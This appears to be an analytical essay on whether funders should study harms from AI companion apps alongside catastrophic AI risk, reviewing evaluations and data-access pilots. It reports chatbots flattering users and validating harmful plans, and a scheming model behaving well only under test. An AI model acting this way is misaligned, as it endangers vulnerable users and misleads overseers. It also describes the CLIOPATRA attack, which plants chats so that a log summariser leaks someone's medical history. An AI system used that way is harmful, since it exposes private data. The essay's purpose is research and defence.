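Expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so a funder can use it to compare a likely small benefit with an unlikely enormous one. Suppose a funder has $1 million and two applicants, one who wants to study companion apps and another who works on preventing a catastrophe.

Companion apps cause their users to lose a total of 100,000 healthy years of life each year, or 1 million over ten years. The study has a 10% chance of changing how companies design the apps, and the change would prevent 5% of the harm.

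1 million years × 10% × 5% = 5,000 years

The catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in the same ten years and would kill eight billion people with an average of 40 years left to live.

8 billion × 40 years × 1% = 3.2 billion years

The 1% is roughly in line with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century. The catastrophe grant only has to remove one part in 640,000 of this risk to do as much good as the companion study. The table shows how that break-even point moves when one assumption changes.

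| Change | Companion study saves | Catastrophe grant must remove |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 years | 1 part in 640,000 |
| Companion apps do ten times the harm | 50,000 years | 1 part in 64,000 |
| The study has a 1% chance of changing design | 500 years | 1 part in 6.4 million |
| Catastrophe has a 10% chance | 5,000 years | 1 part in 6.4 million |
| Future generations make the loss 100 times larger | 5,000 years | 1 part in 64 million |

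If $1 billion of research removed 1% of the risk, each $1 million would, on average, remove one part in 100,000 and save 32,000 years. That is more than six times the 5,000 years the companion study would save. But if companion apps did ten times as much harm, the study would save 50,000 years and should get the money.

How much attention companion apps should get depends mostly on how much harm they do, how likely a study is to change them, and how much a grant for work on catastrophic risk would reduce that risk. Large studies could measure the harm from companion apps. The effect of a grant on catastrophic risk is probably impossible to measure, because a catastrophe that doesn't happen leaves no record of which grant prevented it. Such a grant could even increase the risk, for example by making a dangerous model look safe enough to release.

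The funder doesn't have to give everything to one side either, because researchers usually learn more from the first study of a question than from the tenth. Suppose each companion study saves half as many years as the one before (5,000, then 2,500, then 1,250), while every catastrophe grant saves 3,200. The best plan is then to fund one companion study and spend the rest on catastrophe grants.

### Replies to this argument

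Critics answer that companion apps are harming people now, whereas catastrophe is a forecast. They are only partly right, because the average effects in trials are close to zero and nobody knows the rate of serious harm. They can fairly say that the harm is measurable. A funder can learn within a year or two whether a companion study found anything, and can stop paying if it didn't. This makes the funding easier to manage, but it isn't evidence that the harm is larger.

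Researching companion chatbots and entertainment apps early is cheap compared with regulating them late. Nobody knows how many teenagers Character.AI protected when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s, or how many lost something that helped them. A small study beforehand would have cost very little compared with the lawsuits against the company.

Most early studies will look at uses that turn out to be harmless. If one flagged use in 20 is seriously harmful and each study costs $100,000 (both numbers are invented), finding a harmful one costs $2 million on average. The finding then helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users despite its own research on dependence.

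Critics also argue that researchers in other fields lack access to models and logs. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, wanted to follow users of role-play companions day by day, but platform access and ethics constraints kept them from adding their own measurements to Character.AI. They built an imitation of it instead, with characters modelled on 500 popular ones. Lack of access is a real obstacle, but companies could remove it by giving psychologists the data. It is a better argument for opening the logs than for moving alignment researchers to companion apps, except where a study needs alignment researchers' tools, as the steering-vector trial by Kirk and colleagues did.

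The reply most likely to persuade someone who cares only about catastrophe is that sycophancy, manipulation and dependence are themselves alignment failures. If training on users' approval can teach ChatGPT to flatter, similar training could make a more capable system fail more seriously. Smaller failures of this kind already appear in tests of companion chatbots. In *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship in Chinese and English, models built for role-play ranked near the bottom even though they were the most immersive.

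Nobody seems to have shown that a remedy for flattery in AI models also works for scheming. It may not, because a model can flatter users without having a hidden goal, while a scheming model would try to behave well in tests. Researchers could take a method that reduces manipulation in companion chats and check whether it also reduces deception by AI agents doing office work. If it did, companion apps would be a useful place to develop safety methods, because failures there are common and mostly recoverable. Until then, the possibility that remedies transfer justifies only slightly more attention to companion research.

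Even a funder who gives most of its money to catastrophic risk therefore has good reason to pay for a few early studies of companion apps, though the replies don't justify allocating research in proportion to use. Some safety institutions already fund such studies. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, for example, paid for the audit of five apps by Rauh, Pandit and their colleagues.

### A procedure for deciding

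A funder or laboratory could use the following procedure. The numbers are suggestions, and each organisation should set its own before it sees any results, because researchers tend to want more studies and product teams tend to want to stop.

1. **Review use every six months.** A laboratory can count users, hours and the heaviest 5% of users in its own logs. A funder has to rely on surveys, web traffic and app stores.
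2. **Flag a use** if it has doubled since the last review, if at least a tenth of its users are probably minors, or if the heaviest 5% spend more than two hours a day on it.
3. **Commission a small study** of each flagged use without waiting for proof of harm. A randomised trial with about 800 people can usually detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.
4. **Pay for more** if the study finds an effect that large, if heavy users do clearly worse, or if the plausible number of seriously harmed people exceeds a limit set in advance.
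5. **Stop** if the whole confidence interval lies within 0.2 standard deviations of zero and incident reports show nothing unusual. The use then goes back to the six-monthly review.

The limit in step 4 should be a number of people as well as a rate. If none of 800 participants comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 800 (a standard approximation for a 95% upper confidence limit). In a product with 10 million users, that would be about 37,500 people. A reassuring result from a small trial should therefore end research into average effects, but not research into rare, serious harms.

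People also disagree about what should count as a warning. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed parents and child development experts real chats between young people and Character.AI characters. Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or a flirtatious remark as high risk, while experts looked for repeated references to self-harm or lasting dependence. A funder can use both approaches, since one grave report should be enough to start a small study, but only a pattern should lead to a large one.

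Choosing which outcomes to measure also involves values. At the Stanford workshop that Linthicum reports on, participants disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster and how far companies should restrict erotic role-play among adults. A study that counts all intimacy as harm would build one side of that disagreement into its definition of harm. It is safer to measure outcomes that nearly everyone cares about, such as sleep, distress and time with friends.

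In a small study, Deng and colleagues paid each of 102 people up to AU$40 to chat with a character for a week and then stop for a week. At that rate, paying 800 people would cost up to AU$32,000, though staff and clinical support would cost far more. Depression scores fell during the week of chatting in the two groups that began with the highest scores. In one of those groups, scores rose again after the chats stopped.

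That group had only ten people, and the study had no comparison group without a companion. The paper gives a p-value of 0.04 for the rise, but its test statistic of 1.05 would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.29. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it isn't evidence that stopping is harmful.

### Analysing logs without reading the chats

Laboratories already have a tool for the regular review. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system, now called Anthropic Insights. One language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. A program groups similar summaries and discards small groups, and another model gives each remaining group a title and a description. A final model removes descriptions that still contain private information. An analyst might learn what percentage of chats were role-playing adventures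 without reading any of them.

The system put 94% of about 19,500 synthetic chats in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so computing costs don't justify leaving these uses unstudied. The system can also find uses that nobody thought to search for.

Analysing Claude conversations has three weaknesses as a way to study companionship. It treats each conversation separately, so one person's 30 nightly chats may look unrelated. It doesn't show how people were doing a month after they wrote. And the published studies leave out products that business customers build on Claude, so they miss companion apps that run on it.

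Privacy is a further problem. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system with synthetic medical chats. They assumed the attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could plant chats designed to make the system's summary reveal that person's medical history. The attack recovered the history in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it named a condition. They argue that it could be adapted to other sensitive subjects, which would include romance and sex.

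They did not attack the live system, where an outsider might need to plant an enormous number of chats, but they showed that automated privacy checks can miss serious leaks. Some systems offer mathematical guarantees of privacy, and companies that want to publish findings about intimate chats have a strong reason to use them.

### Simulated users in long conversations

Companies and outsiders can also test a companion by having a language model play the user. For *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) created nine personas. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and the ninth belonged to the misogynistic "incel" subculture. Language models drafted the personas and a clinical psychologist chose the most plausible versions.

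Gemini 2.5 Flash played the personas, and a checking program made it rewrite any message that didn't suit the character or the scenario. Each persona first chatted with Replika about its childhood, work and friends, because an app may treat a new account differently. It then went through scenarios of up to 15 turns each. The test covered 25 scenarios and 1,674 exchanges, and GPT-5 labelled each reply as harmful or not.

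| Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Eating disorder: compensating for food eaten | 62.5% |
| Post-traumatic stress: alcohol or drugs | 56.2% |
| Any persona: risky sexual role-play | 48.6% |
| Depression: withdrawing from people | 46.9% |
| Incel: violent fantasy | 31.2% |
| Depression: active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
| Anxiety: all four scenarios | 0% |
| All exchanges with Replika | 15.2% |

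Replika was hardly ever hostile. It supported or echoed the persona in 91% of its replies, and this became dangerous when the persona planned something harmful. For example, it offered to help a persona stick to a plan not to eat for a day. When Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI, 35.7% of the replies were harmful.

The overall rates depend on the choice of scenarios, so they don't estimate how often real users get harmful replies. The percentages for each scenario are consistent with only 16 replies per persona, which would make them imprecise. GPT-5's labels matched human judgement in 86.8% of the 250 exchanges that the researchers checked, but if 15.2% of those exchanges were harmful, labelling every exchange harmless would give 84.8% agreement. The researchers should therefore also report how many harmful replies GPT-5 missed.

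*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, limited to suicide risk. Researchers from Singapore's media regulator and FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each, in which simulated users had suicidal thoughts or a plan. They used GPT-5.4 to count instances of nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as normalising suicide or replacing professional help.

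| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85.0–92.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok is a general assistant but did about as badly as the companion apps, so a funder that studied only products sold as companions would miss it. Grok also recognised the user's crisis in 85% of conversations, so a test that checks only whether a chatbot notices danger would have passed it too often.

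The two tests seem to disagree about Replika, which made no harmful replies to active suicidal thoughts in one and many in the other. They probably used different versions of the app, and Liao and colleagues used a much longer list of harmful behaviours and included explicit planning. Six experts reviewed the definitions in that list, but the results include no human check of GPT-5.4's labels. Comparing scores from different tests will be of little use until teams share definitions.

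*CompanionBench* warns that a single model judging the chats may also favour models from its own family. *EMPATH* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots in English and Mexican Spanish, therefore uses models from different companies as its simulated user and its judge. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether models gradually reinforce attachment, uses two independent judges.

Simulated users are a harder problem, because they don't behave like people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations about practical tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that used a general model with a persona averaged between 309 and 2,102. These simulators also revealed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback, which makes them easier for a chatbot to handle.

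*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people and found that more capable models did not necessarily simulate people more faithfully. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were more polite and asked more questions than real ones. *VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a test of mental-health chatbots, notes that simulated patients may reproduce stereotypes and that there is no clear standard for a realistic chat with a distressed person.

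In tests of companion apps, a talkative, cooperative simulated user may make an app look safer than it is, while one instructed to keep bringing up self-harm may make it look less safe. Simulated users can't become lonelier or lose sleep, and a 20-turn test covers only a single evening for a heavy user. These tests are most useful for comparing two versions of a product before release and for choosing which behaviours to study in people.

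### Security reviews and incident reports

A security review examines what an app's features allow its owner and malicious users to do. In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) found 489 companion apps in Apple's and Google's stores and walked through 30 of them: the ten with the most reviews, ten others from the top tenth, and ten from the remainder. One researcher signed up for each app, explored its menus, sent nine scripted messages and then tried to delete the account.

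The review covered risks to people who don't use the apps as well as to users. Some apps have features that could let a user recreate a real person's likeness without consent, sometimes in sexual images. Logs and surveys of users would probably miss these victims. A review is also fast enough to cover obscure products that psychologists may never study.

But a review that finds opportunities for harm can't show how often people take them. Brigham and colleagues looked only at the interface, so they would have missed a leaking database. They also left out general assistants. Linthicum's report calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category", which suggests that assistants need a separate review.

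Incident reports could reveal the rare harms that trials miss. Strauss and colleagues call the databases of AI incidents piecemeal and suggest treating lawsuits as early warnings. Databases and lawsuits both overrepresent dramatic cases. If newspapers cover one death, reports about that product will rise even if it has not become more dangerous. A product with ten times the users will also collect more reports at the same level of risk.

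A useful scheme would record the product and its version, the user's age group, how long the person had used the product and what happened. Companies would have to supply the number of users in each age group so that researchers could calculate rates. Researchers would also need rates for similar people who don't use the product.

### Giving outsiders access to data

In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let outside researchers use its log-analysis system. According to Anthropic's *enabling independent research* (2026), teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The teams saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic could review their papers for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that would help people misuse Claude, but had no other say in the findings.

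None of the teams studied companionship itself. The Oxford team came closest and found, in early results, that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer. That could mean warmth cheers people up or that Claude is warmer to cheerful people.

The pilot was slow because staff checked every result by hand before sharing it. The teams wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, and a badly worded question could sort conversations into misleading categories. Nobody could read the conversations to catch such mistakes, so the teams tested their questions on a public collection of chats. Those chats were more casual and creative than ordinary use of Claude, and some questions that worked on them failed on the real data. A question about whether someone is lonely would probably be harder to get right than most.

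Anthropic also chose the partners and paid for the runs. It excluded business customers from the pilot, as it had from its own studies. Outside auditors failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors didn't consider that a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, might plant chats to expose someone.

People can also donate their own chats, so researchers don't need a company's permission. For the study by Yu and colleagues, 11 people aged 13 to 21 donated 253 chat logs. Researchers can then read whole conversations and ask the donors how they felt, but volunteers may leave out their most embarrassing chats, and 11 people are too few to represent millions of users.

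Strauss and colleagues want companies to open their data through a standard interface, with legal protection ("safe harbours") from lawsuits that result. The protection would have to cover good-faith research but leave companies responsible for harm they already knew about. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, recommends making transparency compulsory and reviewing the effects of any law after it passes. Compulsory reporting would cover companion companies that never volunteer for a pilot, but a company could still report very few dependent users if it chose its own definition of dependence.
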